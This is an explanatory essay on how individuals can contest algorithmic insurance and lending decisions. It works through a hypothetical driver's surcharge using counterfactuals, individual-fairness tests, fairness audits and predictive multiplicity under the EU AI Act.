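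Anchors has the same limitation, since a rule that conflicts with a sound reason for approval may be wrong only about other people it covers. LIME provides even weaker evidence. If it indicates that a higher income lowers someone's estimated chance of repaying, the estimates may be off even if every decision is correct. These results also depend on the intuition being correct, and it may not be. Very high incomes, for example, sometimes come from unstable self-employment.

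An explanation can still be enough to get a review. Huang and Grote set a lower standard for evidence that should trigger a review than for evidence that should overturn the decision, and a review requires only a serious possibility of error. The driver could therefore cite a strange explanation in her first letter, but she will need stronger evidence to get the decision overturned.

She also shouldn't let the insurer choose the explanation. Many different changes can reverse the same decision, and the company may disclose only those that don't embarrass it. Huang and Grote argue that a person should be able to rely on any of them, including "if you were white, you would have been offered an interview", even if a smaller change would also have reversed the decision. Such a counterfactual can be enough on its own, because the objection is to using the feature at all. But to find them all,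 a company would have to test combinations of features too, and ten possibly forbidden features already make 1,023 combinations. Huang and Grote therefore propose letting people run a limited number of their own queries on the model.

### Correcting the inputs

Freiesleben and colleagues propose a similar idea called what-if access. The person chooses a few relevant sets of inputs, and the company tells her what the model predicts for each. If she proves that the company used the wrong data, and the model gives a different decision for the right data, the company should reverse its decision.

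Suppose the app recorded 4,000 kilometres and 80 hard brakes, or 2.0 per 100 kilometres. On some nights a colleague drove the driver home from work, and the app counted those trips as her driving. They account for 1,000 kilometres and 35 of the hard brakes. Without them, she braked hard 45 times in 3,000 kilometres, or 1.5 times per 100. She asks the insurer to recalculate every feature, including her number of night trips, and run the model again. If the new score is 7.4 percent, she is below the threshold and should get her 360 euros back.

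The insurer will find that hard to resist. If it said the model was unreliable for the corrected data, it would have to explain why it trusted the same model to impose the surcharge. The driver accepts the model only for the sake of this argument, and she can still argue separately that it is flawed.

Correcting the data can also backfire. If the colleague had braked hard only five times, removing those trips would leave 75 instances in 3,000 kilometres and raise the driver's rate to 2.5. She should work out the new figures before she complains. She should also ask for one score that leaves out all the disputed trips and another that leaves out only those she can show her colleague drove, for example with the work rota and the colleague's phone records. The second score shows whether she can win with the proof she has.

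Stewart (2026) argues in *Beyond Explanation* that people should have a right to test a system this way before they sue, without the company having to reveal the model's internals. In a collection of legal cases about algorithms, Stewart found that challengers with some access to evidence won 101 of 109 resolved cases, while those without it won 1 of 11. Stewart coded all the cases alone and warns that the difference almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, so it doesn't show how much access would help the driver.

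### Evidence the model never considered

Sometimes the data are correct but leave out something important. Freiesleben and colleagues call a fact "overruling evidence" if taking it into account would move the person's true probability across the threshold. In their example, a professor accuses a student of cheating because of her submitted answers. She then produces handwritten notes and earlier drafts, which would change a reasonable professor's mind.

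Suppose the insurer's model predicts the driver's risk for the coming year from months of night driving. Before the insurer set the premium, her hospital had agreed to move her to day shifts. The recorded trips are accurate but a poor guide to how she will drive. She can send the insurer her new contract and ask for her score with the commutes moved to daytime. The effect of the junction where she has to brake hard is more difficult to contest, because the model may have no input for road design. She could ask for her score without those hard brakes, but she would still have to show that they don't signal dangerous driving.

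How strong does her evidence have to be? In terms of odds, the standard formula is

new odds of a claim = old odds × (how common the evidence is among drivers who will claim / how common it is among those who won't)

A 9 percent risk means odds of 0.09 / 0.91, or about 0.099, and the 8 percent threshold means odds of about 0.087. The driver therefore needs evidence that is at least 14 percent more common among drivers who won't claim than among those who will. Someone with a score of 20 percent would need evidence that is nearly three times as common among drivers who won't claim. Both comparisons must be between drivers with the same recorded features, or the insurer would count some facts twice. Having no previous accidents, for example, adds nothing if the model already includes it.

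The insurer rarely has the figures to make this comparison, so the driver has to do the explaining. Freiesleben and colleagues call this a reversal of roles and expect it to end in negotiation. They think a decision maker should be most willing to listen when its model performs poorly or the prediction is very uncertain.

They also give a mathematical reason to consider new evidence. If predictions are as good as the available information allows, they say, using more information never increases the expected number of wrong decisions. When every mistake counts equally, this is guaranteed only for a threshold of 50 percent. Suppose a lender with an 80 percent threshold approves a group whose members each seem to have an 81 percent chance of repaying. New information splits the group into halves with chances of 79 and 83 percent. The lender now refuses the first half, most of whom would have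 repaid, and its share of wrong decisions about the group rises from 19 to 48 percent. The argument holds if the lender weights each kind of mistake by the cost that its threshold implies, which is probably what a lender cares about.

Some people will have no evidence that the prediction about them is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues mention a loan applicant who looks certain to default but would later win the lottery and repay. A lender who refuses the loan would be wrong about what will happen, but nobody could have shown that at the time.

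### Why recourse is a different request

If the driver switches to day shifts because of the surcharge, she is using recourse, which can only lower a later premium. If she agreed to switch before the insurer set the premium, she can use her day-shift contract to contest it.

Recourse and contestation also require different information. For recourse, the driver needs to know about things she can change, such as how hard she brakes, while to contest the prediction she may need to know about things she can't or shouldn't have to change, such as her age or her colleague's driving. A company that offers only the easiest way to lower next year's premium therefore tells her little about whether this year's is right. Huang and Grote note that recourse assumes a cooperative relationship, in which the person trusts the company's advice. In a dispute, the company may not want her to find its mistake.

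Even as recourse, a counterfactual may be bad advice. Advising a nurse to make half as many night trips doesn't explain how she should get home, and changing one feature can change others. If she takes a quieter but longer route, she may brake less but drive further. Good recourse should change the person's true state as well as the prediction. If the driver leaves her phone at home on difficult trips, her score may improve although she is no safer.

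She can brake more gently while she contests the surcharge. But she should say in her letters that she is not accepting the score.

### A right to be an exception

Correcting the inputs and producing new evidence both leave most of the work to the driver. Cen and Raghavan (2022), in *The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule*, would shift much of it to the company. They argue that a company shouldn't presume its model suits a particular person just because it performs well on average. Before making a decision that could harm her, the company should take reasonable care to rule out that she is an exception, and more care when the possible harm is greater.

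Under one proposal, three factors determine whether the company has done enough: harm, individualization and uncertainty. The level of harm determines how strict the standards for the other two should be. Individualization is how much relevant information about the person the model uses. Adding more helps only up to a point, because it leaves the model fewer similar people to learn from. Uncertainty includes both gaps in knowledge that more data could fill and events that nobody can foresee.

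A person can invoke the right without proving that a decision was mistaken. A judge who decided sentences by tossing a coin would get some of them right, but the method would still be unacceptable. However, a person can't cancel a decision she dislikes just by calling herself an exception, since a company can take proper care and still be wrong.

Cen and Raghavan suggest a procedure for challenging predictions, modelled on US disparate impact claims. The person first shows that the company failed to consider one of the three factors properly. The company can answer that it could not have done better without great expense or disproportionate harm to others. The person can then win by proposing a better procedure that avoids both. This approach would have changed the argument in *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld a sentence even though the judge had consulted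 a risk score calculated by a secret method. The court reasoned that Loomis could have denied or explained the information in the report. Cen and Raghavan think this reasoning placed an enormous burden on him and that the score's general accuracy did not show that it suited his case.

The proposal is not law, and it would do less for the driver than for Loomis. A surcharge of 360 euros is a modest harm, so a brief check might satisfy the proposal. The uncertainty factor also needs adjustment for insurance. Nobody can know whether she will have an accident, and if that alone counted against the insurer, it could never charge anyone more. She has a better argument if the 9 percent estimate is unreliable. If reasonable estimates of her risk range from 6 to 12 percent, being one point over the threshold is a weak reason to impose the surcharge.

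More generally, exceptions favour people who are good at arguing. Suppose 100 of the 1,000 drivers who pay the surcharge have equally good grounds for an exemption, but only 30 have the time, confidence and command of the language to write a convincing letter. Those 30 get back 10,800 euros between them. If the insurer recovers the money from all 10,000 customers, the other 70 pay about one euro more on top of a surcharge they shouldn't owe. Some drivers with weak cases will also write excellent letters, and reviewers may not be able to tell these from strong cases. Dawid points out that professionals are often very confident in individual judgements that turn out to be far from valid.

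Dawid suggests that a statute could specify which characteristics a risk assessment should use. This would treat eloquent and inarticulate people the same way, but the assessment would ignore the nurse's new contract unless she could appeal. Dawid accepts that someone might appeal over omitted information if they make a good case.

The objection applies less to Cen and Raghavan's version than to an ordinary appeal, because the company has to check for exceptions before anyone complains. Using the most favourable prediction when good models disagree, as Roth and colleagues suggest for Kasey, would require no letter. The insurer should also apply a successful argument to everyone it fits. If one driver shows that hard braking at a particular junction doesn't predict accidents, the insurer should remove that braking from every driver's score and refund what other drivers paid because of it.

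## Testing whether similar people were treated alike

A driver who can't show that her score is wrong may still be able to show that her insurer charges a very similar driver much less. She doesn't have to know her true risk or belong to a protected group to do this. But she needs a way to measure how similar two drivers are, and the insurer may prefer a different measure.

### A limit on the gap between two people

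Individual fairness is the requirement that people who are similar for the task at hand receive similar outcomes. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, turned this idea into a formula, which researchers often write as

D(Mx, My) ≤ L × d(x, y)

x and y are any two people. M is the decision procedure, and Mx is the outcome it gives to x or, if the procedure involves chance, the probability of each possible outcome. D is the gap between the two people's outcomes. The similarity metric, d, measures how much two people differ in ways that matter for a given decision, and is 0 if they don't differ in any of those ways. The constant L determines how large a gap in outcomes each unit of d can justify. Dwork and colleagues leave L out, which is the same as setting it to 1. Mathematicians call this limit on the gap a Lipschitz condition.

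Fleisher (2021), in *What's Fair about Individual Fairness?*, gives the example of two college applicants from the same high school with similar grades and test scores. The metric puts them 0.01 apart, but the admissions model scores one at 0.9 and the other, whose family is less wealthy, at 0.7. The gap of 0.2 between their scores is twenty times the limit of 0.01.

For prices, let 1 on the outcome scale stand for 2,000 euros, and let L be 1. The premiums of two drivers at distance 0.05 may then differ by up to 0.05 × 2,000 = 100 euros. If one pays 1,200 euros and the other 900, the 300-euro gap is a violation. Now suppose one of them drives more at night, and a different metric gives night driving more weight and puts them at distance 0.2. The limit rises to 400 euros and the violation disappears, although the drivers and their premiums are the same. Raising L from 1 to 4 would have the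 same effect.

The formula doesn't mention groups, so both drivers could be white men of the same age. It applies to every pair of people, so one pair is enough to violate it. Ben-David, Gourdeau and colleagues (2025), in *What's Individual about Individual Fairness?*, see this as the main difference from group fairness. Two similar people with different outcomes remain evidence of unfairness whatever happens to everyone else, whereas adding or removing one person can change whether a company passes a test of equal approval rates. They also argue that a fairness rule should identify who is worse off, but the formula measures only the size of the gap between outcomes.

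The hypothetical driver's insurer will break the rule if it has similar customers on either side of its threshold. She scored 9 percent and pays 1,260 euros, while her neighbour scored 7.9 percent and pays 900. This 360-euro gap is acceptable only if the two customers are at least 0.18 apart. Räz (2023) notes in *Gerrymandering Individual Fairness* that a model's scores can satisfy the condition while decisions based on a threshold do not. The insurer could avoid the jump by raising the premium gradually, for example from 900 euros at a risk of 4 percent to 1,260 at 12 percent. The driver would then pay 1,125 euros and her neighbour 1,075.50, but customers between 4 and 8 percent would pay more than they do now.

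Fleisher cites an objection by Johnson and Jordan that a strict similarity rule would forbid sharp cutoffs such as a minimum driving age. But a fixed age is easy to know and check, whereas an insurer that already calculates each customer's risk has less need for a sudden jump in price.

Yes-or-no decisions can't change gradually, so Dwork and colleagues let the decision procedure use chance. Two applicants near the threshold would have similar probabilities of approval, but one might get a loan and the other not. If a lender works this way, an applicant has to compare probabilities, because different results don't prove that the lender treated the two applicants differently.

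### Who decides how alike two people are?

Dwork and colleagues admit that justifying the metric is one of the hardest parts of their approach. They want it to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator to typically impose it or a civil rights organisation to propose it.

A regulator could ask a panel of experts to judge how similar pairs of customers are, and then publish a metric based on their answers. Customers could check it in advance, and the insurer could not change it after a complaint. The work would be expensive, and the panel could judge only a few of the nearly 50 million pairs that 10,000 customers form. Fleisher points out that the experts must first decide which features may fairly count. For the nurse on night shifts, choosing how much weight to give night driving practically settles the dispute. Fleisher adds that some moral values can't be measured on a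 common scale, so there may be no correct single number for the distance between two people. These are good reasons not to treat the metric as a definition of fairness, but weaker reasons not to publish one, because somebody has to decide how much night driving counts, and the insurer now does so in private.

Researchers have also tried to learn metrics from the judgements of people who need not be experts. Ilvento (2019), in *Metric Learning for Individual Fairness*, approximates a metric from a limited number of questions to a human arbiter. *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models* (2026) uses questions about whether one person is more like a second or a third, which people may find easier to answer. Jung and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting and Enforcing Subjective Individual Fairness*, ask only which pairs of people should be treated about the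 same, and don't assume that any metric fits the answers. These methods could give customers a say. But Fleisher warns that people have systematic biases, often without knowing it, which a metric learned from them would share. Whoever picks the participants and the facts they see also has a lot of control over the result.

An experiment on criminal justice shows how far people can disagree with a similarity metric. Nguyen, Lazar and colleagues (2025), in *Which Demographic Features Are Relevant for Individual Fairness Evaluation of U.S. Recidivism*, showed 234 people 14 pairs of real defendants from Maryland. A similarity function had rated the two defendants in each pair as highly similar, but a model had rated one as low-risk and the other as high-risk. Participants who saw only the defendants' criminal histories called the different predictions fair 54 percent of the time. The figure was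 56 percent for those who also saw race, 54 for sex and 58 for age, and none of the differences was statistically significant. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a metric should consider age and sex but ignore race. The ratings alone can't support that conclusion, and their case for including age relies partly on legal arguments. For anyone building a metric, the more worrying result is that participants accepted opposite predictions for "highly similar" people more than half the time.

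An insurer can also learn a metric from its own data at little cost, by giving more weight to features that predict claims. Dwork and colleagues suggest that machine learning could help build the metric, especially for comparing people within the same group. Eva (2024), in *Individual Fairness, Base Rate Tracking and the Lipschitz Condition*, objects that the metric would depend on a second predictive model, which may itself be unfair. Testing that model for individual fairness would require another metric, and so on. Eva adds that several equally accurate models may produce very different metrics, with no principled way to choose between them. The insurer would also control the data and the method. If it defined similarity by its own risk score, it would be testing the score against itself, and nobody could use the result to show that the score ignores something important.

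A causal approach compares a person with a hypothetical version of herself. *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024) describes counterfactual fairness, which requires that the result would have been the same if the person's protected attribute had been different. In the simplest version that Benítez-Peña and colleagues describe, the analyst changes only that attribute, as in the paired test of Italian insurance quotes. This method avoids weighing dozens of features, but it can't detect a harm unrelated to a protected characteristic. An auditor could adapt the idea and ask what the nurse would pay if she worked days. Her night trips would disappear, but she might brake more often in daytime traffic. The answer depends on what the person building the causal model assumes about how working hours affect driving.

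The driver will probably have to complain without an official metric, but she can work backwards from the price. A gap of 300 euros on a scale of 2,000 requires a distance of at least 0.15, three times the distance that would justify a gap of 100 euros. She can show the insurer both records and ask which difference between them justifies the 300 euros. If the insurer cites night driving, she at least knows what to contest.

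### Searching for violating pairs

An auditor who has the customer file and a metric can list the closest pairs and look for large price gaps. An outside auditor who can only query the model has to limit the number of queries. One query per person is enough to compare everyone in the sample with everyone else, so 200 queries allow 200 × 199 / 2 = 19,900 comparisons. If one pair in 10,000 is a violation, the outside auditor can expect to find about two.

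Finding a match for one particular person this way is much harder. If one customer in 1,000 is similar enough to the driver and pays much less, a random sample of 200 has only an 18 percent chance of including such a customer. The auditor would need to sample about 3,000 people for a 95 percent chance.

The auditor can save queries by starting from the driver's record. Suppose an altered copy, at distance 0.1, gets a premium 360 euros lower. The auditor asks for the price of a record halfway between the two, keeps the half with the larger change in price, and repeats. After five rounds, the remaining two records are about 0.003 apart under a metric that measures straight-line distance. If the premium changes in a single step, their prices still differ by 360 euros, although the rule allows only about 6. The search takes seven queries, including those for the first two records.

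The search may produce records that no real driver could have, such as one with many night trips and no mileage. Ben-David and colleagues caution that counting hypothetical people as evidence may be too strict. Even a realistic invented record shows only how the model behaves, so the auditor should look for a real customer with a similar record.

Many audits instead compare each person with their nearest neighbours, often the ten people with the most similar data, and average the differences in how they were treated. This average can hide a large difference from one neighbour. If nine of the driver's ten neighbours pay the same as she does and the tenth pays 360 euros less, the average difference is only 36 euros. The ten nearest people may also be quite unlike her if her driving is unusual.

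The list of neighbours can be unstable too. Maity (2026), in *A Geometric Theory of Robust Fairness Audits*, studies what happens when small errors or changes in the data alter who counts as a neighbour, while the model's predictions stay the same. If each person's record moves by at most ε, the distance between two people changes by at most 2ε. A neighbour may therefore move 2ε further away while someone outside the list moves 2ε closer. Maity proves that the list is certain to stay the same if

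distance to the nearest non-neighbour − distance to the farthest neighbour > 4ε

For example, if the driver's tenth neighbour is at distance 0.050 and the eleventh person is at 0.054, the difference is 0.004, so the guarantee holds only for data errors below 0.001. When gaps range from 0 to 1, replacing one of ten neighbours can change the average by up to 0.1, or 200 euros on the price scale.

Maity tested this on three public datasets using logistic regression, a standard statistical method. The lists were much less stable for COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, than for the datasets on income and bank marketing. Audits that used the median gap, or an average without the most extreme values, were more stable than audits that used only the worst neighbour.

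A steadier score isn't necessarily more useful to the driver, since the one neighbour who pays 360 euros less would barely affect the median. An auditor could report both the median and the worst pair, and check whether that pair still violates the rule when the data change slightly. If a pair is at distance 0.05 and each record could be off by 0.01, the true distance could be up to 0.07. The limit would then be 140 euros, so a gap of 300 euros would still violate the rule. This check accounts for errors in the data but not for a badly chosen metric. Maity's experiments used ordinary geometric distance between the recorded features, which can be stable and still give night driving the wrong weight.

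### Passing the test while treating people badly

A company can satisfy the Lipschitz condition by treating everyone equally badly. Dwork and colleagues note that a procedure that gives everyone the same outcome always passes. Fleisher gives the examples of a college that rejects every applicant and a risk model whose creators raise everyone's score by the same amount for no reason. He concludes that individual fairness can't define fairness and should be one tool among several. Räz replies that rejecting everyone would seriously harm an institution that needed to accept some people. That reply is less reassuring for insurance premiums, because an insurer could add 300 euros to all of them and keep every customer who couldn't find a better offer. The driver would need a different argument against that increase, such as that her expected claims don't justify it.

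The condition also doesn't determine who should get the better outcome. If the prices for two drivers at distance 0.05 may differ by 100 euros, the insurer could charge the safer driver 100 euros more. Räz shows how to reverse the ranking within part of a population and still meet the condition. Suppose an employer scores job applicants' suitability from 0 to 1, then reverses the order of those between 0.5 and 0.6, so that an applicant with 0.6 drops to 0.4 and one with 0.5 stays at 0.5. It also lowers every score above 0.6 by 0.2. No two applicants end up further apart than before, but the one who had 0.6 now ranks below the one with 0.5. If one ethnic group has unusually many applicants in the reversed range, the change can lower its average more than that of other groups. Räz calls this gerrymandering individual fairness, by analogy with the manipulation of group audits.

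The choice of features creates another loophole. Räz proves that every model passes if the data identify each person uniquely and the metric puts any two different people at the maximum distance. Detailed telematics could produce such data, since hardly any two drivers have identical trip logs. An insurer that treated every difference as maximal could therefore charge each customer whatever it liked and still pass. Binns (2019), in *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness*, observes that supposedly individually fair models still generalise between people with the same features. Adding features until everyone is unique avoids this, but under such a metric the test no longer protects anyone.

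Räz recommends combining individual fairness with group measures, and requiring models to preserve the order of people where it matters. The second suggestion is useful to a claimant even if she doesn't know how much one hard brake should count against one night trip, because most people would agree that neither should lower a premium. If another driver has more of both, is otherwise the same and pays less, she can object without a numerical metric. Ben-David and colleagues' individual fairness rules include a similar requirement that a less qualified person should not do better than a more qualified one. However, many pairs of drivers can't be compared this way, because one brakes hard more often and the other drives more at night.

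### Would a group test do better?

Eva thinks the problem of choosing a metric is serious enough to reject the Lipschitz condition as a test of fairness. Eva proposes base rate tracking instead, which requires the difference between two groups' average risk scores to match the difference between their actual or expected rates of the event. If 10 percent of one group and 8 percent of another make a claim, their average scores should differ by 2 percentage points. An auditor can calculate this without deciding how similar any two people are.

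Base rate tracking also corrects a weakness that Eva finds in the Lipschitz condition, which limits how differently similar people can be treated but doesn't require dissimilar people to be treated differently. Under the Lipschitz condition, a very safe driver who pays as much as a dangerous one has no complaint.

An insurer could swap the scores of a low-risk woman and a high-risk woman without changing the average for women. Eva accepts that base rate tracking would miss this, but replies that other group criteria would often detect such swaps if there were many of them. Those criteria would not detect the difference between the lender's two models, which refuse different people but have identical error rates for men and women. Eva also says that the Lipschitz condition has no real advantage in such cases without an acceptable metric. That is a fair criticism of a general audit, but two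 records can be so alike that almost any sensible metric would put them close together.

### When the two kinds of fairness conflict

A model can treat all similar people alike and still produce very different average outcomes for two groups. Dwork and colleagues prove that, when no distance between people exceeds 1, the largest gap in averages that the Lipschitz condition allows equals the earthmover distance between the groups. This is the smallest average distance between partners that can be achieved by matching members of one group with members of the other. If it is 0.1, average premiums may differ by 200 euros even though every pair of people satisfies the condition.

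Equalizing the groups' averages without breaking the rule that similar people be treated alike may require ignoring useful information. In an example from Dwork and colleagues, a lender shows better loan offers to people with high credit scores, and nearly all members of a small minority have low scores. If the lender gives the minority the same chance of seeing the better offer as everyone else, it must also give that chance to other people with similarly low scores. It ends up treating everyone the same, regardless of credit score. Dwork and colleagues suggest requiring equal averages between the groups and similar treatment within each group, while relaxing the rule for pairs of people from different groups.

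*On the (In)Compatibility between Group Fairness and Individual Fairness* (Xu and Strohmer, 2024) discusses a looser condition that allows a limited gap in outcomes between people within a small distance of each other. If the permitted gap were 0.1, drivers with identical data but from different groups could pay amounts that differ by up to 200 euros. This leaves some room to correct group averages, but it allows a difference that the strict rule forbids.

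Binns argues that the two kinds of fairness reflect the same moral concerns and rarely conflict once people state their assumptions. *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022) quotes his view that the apparent conflict is "an artifact of the failure to fully articulate assumptions". For example, if the minority's credit scores are low because of past discrimination, the metric should perhaps treat the strongest minority applicants as similar to the strongest majority applicants. But people who disagree about how much past discrimination explains the scores will still disagree about the metric, and the lender still has to choose one.

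This conflict largely doesn't arise for the hypothetical driver, because men and women already pay the same on average. If her insurer has 5,000 female customers, refunding her 360 euros would lower the average price women pay by about 7 cents.

### Comparing models that are all unfair

An institution may have to choose between models that each treat some similar people differently. Ben-David and colleagues propose several ways to compare them, including counting the people who can point to someone similar with a better outcome, estimating how likely a randomly chosen pair is to reveal unfairness, and counting the decisions that would have to change to make a model fair.

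These measures can give opposite impressions. Suppose a lender approves one of 100 similar applicants. The other 99 have evidence of unfair treatment, so the model looks terrible by the first measure. It looks nearly perfect by the third, because the lender would have to change only one decision to treat them all alike. The lender could do this by refusing the applicant it approved, which would make her worse off and help nobody. Ben-David and colleagues note that this possibility might prevent many legal actions. A claimant should therefore ask explicitly for the better outcome, not just for equal treatment.

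They also define a stricter comparison, in which one model is at least as fair as another if every pair that is evidence against the first is also evidence against the second. Anyone the first model mistreats would also be mistreated by the second, so choosing the first doesn't create new victims. But many models can't be ranked this way. A model that mistreats 50 people doesn't rank as fairer than one that mistreats 500 unless every pair that is evidence against it is also evidence against the other. The framework is theoretical and doesn't supply a metric, but it gives an auditor a reason to report who is mistreated as well as how many.

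### What a claimant can prove with a similar case

Suppose the driver finds a colleague with the same insurer, car, postcode and claims history. The colleague drives slightly more, brakes hard slightly more often and makes as many night trips, but pays 900 euros. This is good evidence that the insurer is inconsistent. It doesn't prove that the driver's own price of 1,260 euros is wrong, because the insurer may have undercharged the colleague. If the driver can show that every relevant feature is identical, she has also shown that something else affects the price, such as an unrecorded discount, a random price test or a prediction that she won't switch insurers.

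The insurer may answer that with 10,000 customers, some similar drivers will always fall on opposite sides of a threshold. That is a reasonable defence of the model in general, but it doesn't justify charging this driver 360 euros more. She can make her comparison more convincing by writing down which features matter, and how close two drivers must be, before she learns anyone else's price. Otherwise the insurer can say she searched until she found a favourable case.

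Her legal position is weaker than her evidence. Nguyen and colleagues report that individual fairness has a basis in US constitutional case law, but that no state or federal statute or regulation has made it a specific requirement. In Europe, she could cite the pair when requesting human review or arguing that the processing was unfair, but the GDPR doesn't set a maximum price gap for similar people.

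The easiest way to get a pair is to ask colleagues or relatives with the same insurer to request their own data under Article 15 and share the files with her. Each file should include the features and the score, and they should compare premiums for the same cover and period. If she and 29 other drivers pool their files, they can make 435 comparisons, though only 29 will involve her. She can also ask the insurer what it would charge for her record with one or two changes. If it refuses, she can ask the data protection authority or a court to examine other customers' records under the *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* procedure. Her request should specify the features and the permitted differences, so that an expert can search the records and report the price gaps without naming the other customers.

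## Testing whether an equally accurate model would have decided differently

The driver's surcharge may depend on which of several equally accurate models her insurer chose, even if her data are correct and the insurer charges everyone with a similar record the same price. Equally accurate models can give the same person different predictions, which is called predictive multiplicity.

Whenever models make mistakes, two equally accurate models can decide differently about the same person. If a lender's model is wrong about 16 of every 100 applicants, another model could be wrong about a different 16 and be just as accurate. Freiesleben and colleagues point out that analysts make some of their choices for good reasons, some by convention and some for no reason. They may have no reason, for example, for their choice of random seed, a number that determines the computer's random choices during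 training.

### Counting the verdicts of comparable models

Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026), in *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, describe a way to measure the disagreement that works for any type of model:

1. Find the most accurate model, g₀, and choose a tolerance, ε.
2. Train many more models, each on a new random sample of the training records and with different settings.
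3. Keep every model g for which accuracy(g) ≥ accuracy(g₀) − ε on separate test data.
4. Run the person's record through all the models kept, and count the verdicts.

Researchers call the models that pass step 3 the Rashomon set, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same crime. If n₁ of them approve a person with features x and n₀ refuse, the conflict ratio is

c(x) = min(n₁, n₀) / (n₁ + n₀)

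One measure of disagreement is the share of equally accurate models that give the less common prediction for a person. It ranges from 0, when all the models agree, to 0.5, when they split evenly.

Suppose a lender refuses an applicant and then keeps 100 comparable models, of which 62 refuse her and 38 approve her. Her conflict ratio is 38 / 100 = 0.38. Two models picked at random from the 100 would give her the same decision only 52 percent of the time. The ratio would also be 0.38 if 62 models approved her and 38 refused her, so she should ask for the number of approvals and refusals.

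Frohnapfel and colleagues describe a whole population by its δ-ambiguity, the share of people whose conflict ratio is above a chosen level δ. If 300 of 2,000 applicants have a ratio above 0.3, the 0.3-ambiguity is 15 percent. Setting δ to 0 counts everyone for whom even one model's prediction differs from the others, which can make a mild problem look severe. If 20 models are each wrong about a different 5 percent of people, every person gets one wrong prediction and 19 right ones. The 0-ambiguity is then 100 percent, but nobody's conflict ratio is above 0.05.

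An insurer would have to adapt step 3. If 7 percent of its customers make a claim each year, a model that predicts no claim for anyone is 93 percent accurate but useless for setting prices. The insurer should instead compare how closely the models' estimated risks match actual claims, and then count how many models estimate the driver's risk at more than 8 percent.

### What a conflict ratio proves

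Freiesleben and colleagues prove a theorem about this kind of disagreement. Let d be the decision that the applicant's data warrant, and d̂ the decision of a model drawn at random from those the lender could have built. Then

P(d̂ ≠ d) ≥ min{P(d̂ = approve), P(d̂ = refuse)}

If the applicant's data warrant approval, the 62 percent of models that refuse her are wrong, and if her data warrant refusal, the 38 percent that approve her are wrong. A randomly drawn model therefore has at least a 38 percent chance of being wrong about her.

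This does not mean that there is a 38 percent chance that her refusal was a mistake. The models that refuse her, including the lender's, are all right if her data warrant refusal and all wrong otherwise. The theorem doesn't establish which is more likely. The 62 votes don't show this either, because the models learned from largely the same records and may share the same mistake.

The theorem also assumes that the applicant's data are correct and that the lender has no good reason to think its own model is better than the others. The 100 models are only a sample of those the lender could have built, so the share of all such models that would approve her could plausibly be from 28 to 48 percent. Small samples also tend to understate conflict. If all possible models split evenly on an applicant, a sample of ten would give an average ratio of 0.38, and a sample of 100 would give 0.46.

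Freiesleben and colleagues consider such a conflict grounds for reversing a decision. It is certainly a good reason to review one. But because the theorem concerns a randomly drawn model, it would apply equally to an approval if the lender reversed the refusal. An applicant who wants a reversal therefore needs either a further argument about who should get the benefit of the doubt or another kind of evidence, such as an error in her file.

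The driver should also ask for the scores behind the votes. If half the models estimated her risk at 7.8 percent and half at 8.2, her conflict ratio would be high even though the estimates were close. Her real complaint would then be that the premium jumps by 360 euros at 8 percent. If the estimates ranged from 3 to 20 percent, she could say that the insurer hardly knows what her risk is.

### How the choice of models affects the result

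Frohnapfel and colleagues tested their procedure on US census data from California, using 13 features to predict whether a person has a job. They trained 253 decision trees, which sort people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and varied the size of the trees, the rule for choosing questions and the random seed. They repeated this with different choices of training data. In one version, they trained all 253 trees on the same 7,000 people. In others, they trained each tree on a random resample of those people or on 7,000 new people.

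The trees trained on the same data disagreed least, so this version missed many of the people with conflicting predictions. An experiment by Frohnapfel and colleagues helps explain why. They created artificial data in which half the cases were impossible to predict, so comparable models should have split evenly over them. But 10,000 models trained on the same 8,000 cases made similar predictions even on the unpredictable ones, because they had all learned the same accidental patterns. Just 200 models trained on random resamples came much closer to an even split. If a company changes only the random seed and reports little conflict, that is therefore weak evidence that equally accurate models would agree.

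Resampling alone isn't enough, because most of the disagreement between Barreñada and colleagues' tumour models came from other choices, such as the modelling method. A claimant should ask which choices the company varied.

The results also depend heavily on the tolerance. The best model in the census experiment was right about 77.6 percent of the time, and Frohnapfel and colleagues set the tolerance at 0.1, so they kept every model that was right at least about 67.6 percent of the time. On their 7,000 test cases, the worst acceptable model would make 700 more mistakes than the best. A lender could fairly say that it would never use such a model, so the model's prediction about an applicant is irrelevant. Resampling also revealed more conflict with a tolerance of 0.02 and two other types of model. That supports their advice to resample, but a ratio calculated with the wider tolerance is still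 unconvincing.

Resampling may also exaggerate the conflict. In one version, each tree learned from 2,800 random draws, with repeats, from the 7,000 people, so its training data included only about a third of them. Trees trained on so few people would probably disagree more than models a company builds from all its data. In the census experiment, resampling produced more cases of strong conflict than training each tree on 7,000 new people.

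For very simple trees, a computer can list the entire Rashomon set, so Frohnapfel and colleagues could check their shortcut of training only some of the models. On the COMPAS data about reoffending, more than two million trees qualified, and at least one of them gave a different prediction for about 52 percent of the people. With only 500 trained trees, this fell to 48 percent. Training a few hundred varied models can therefore reveal most of the conflicting predictions, at least among simple trees. A ratio of zero is less conclusive than a high one, because the company may not have trained a model that would have decided differently.

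The company should choose the tolerance and the models without looking at the claimant's record, as Freiesleben and colleagues recommend. Otherwise it could leave out the models that favour her. For the same reason, a claimant's expert who searches until they find one favourable model has proved only that such a model exists.

### Whether the AI Act requires these figures

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to achieve an "appropriate level of accuracy". Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that providers, the companies that develop these systems, must report accuracy for individuals as well as for whole datasets. They rely on Annex IV, which covers the technical file a provider keeps for the authorities, and Article 13, which covers the instructions it gives to deployers, the organisations that use the system. Both refer to accuracy or performance for "specific persons".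 Frohnapfel and colleagues propose conflict ratios as a way to meet this requirement, because a model that is right 84 percent of the time may be unreliable for a particular applicant.

The Act supports Frohnapfel and colleagues' reading less than they suggest. Both provisions refer to "specific persons or groups of persons", but their quotations omit "or groups of persons". A provider could use those words to argue that it complies by reporting accuracy for men and women or for different age groups, as in an ordinary group audit. Article 13 also requires the information only "when appropriate". The word "persons" must mean something different from "groups", so their reading is possible, but it isn't the only one.

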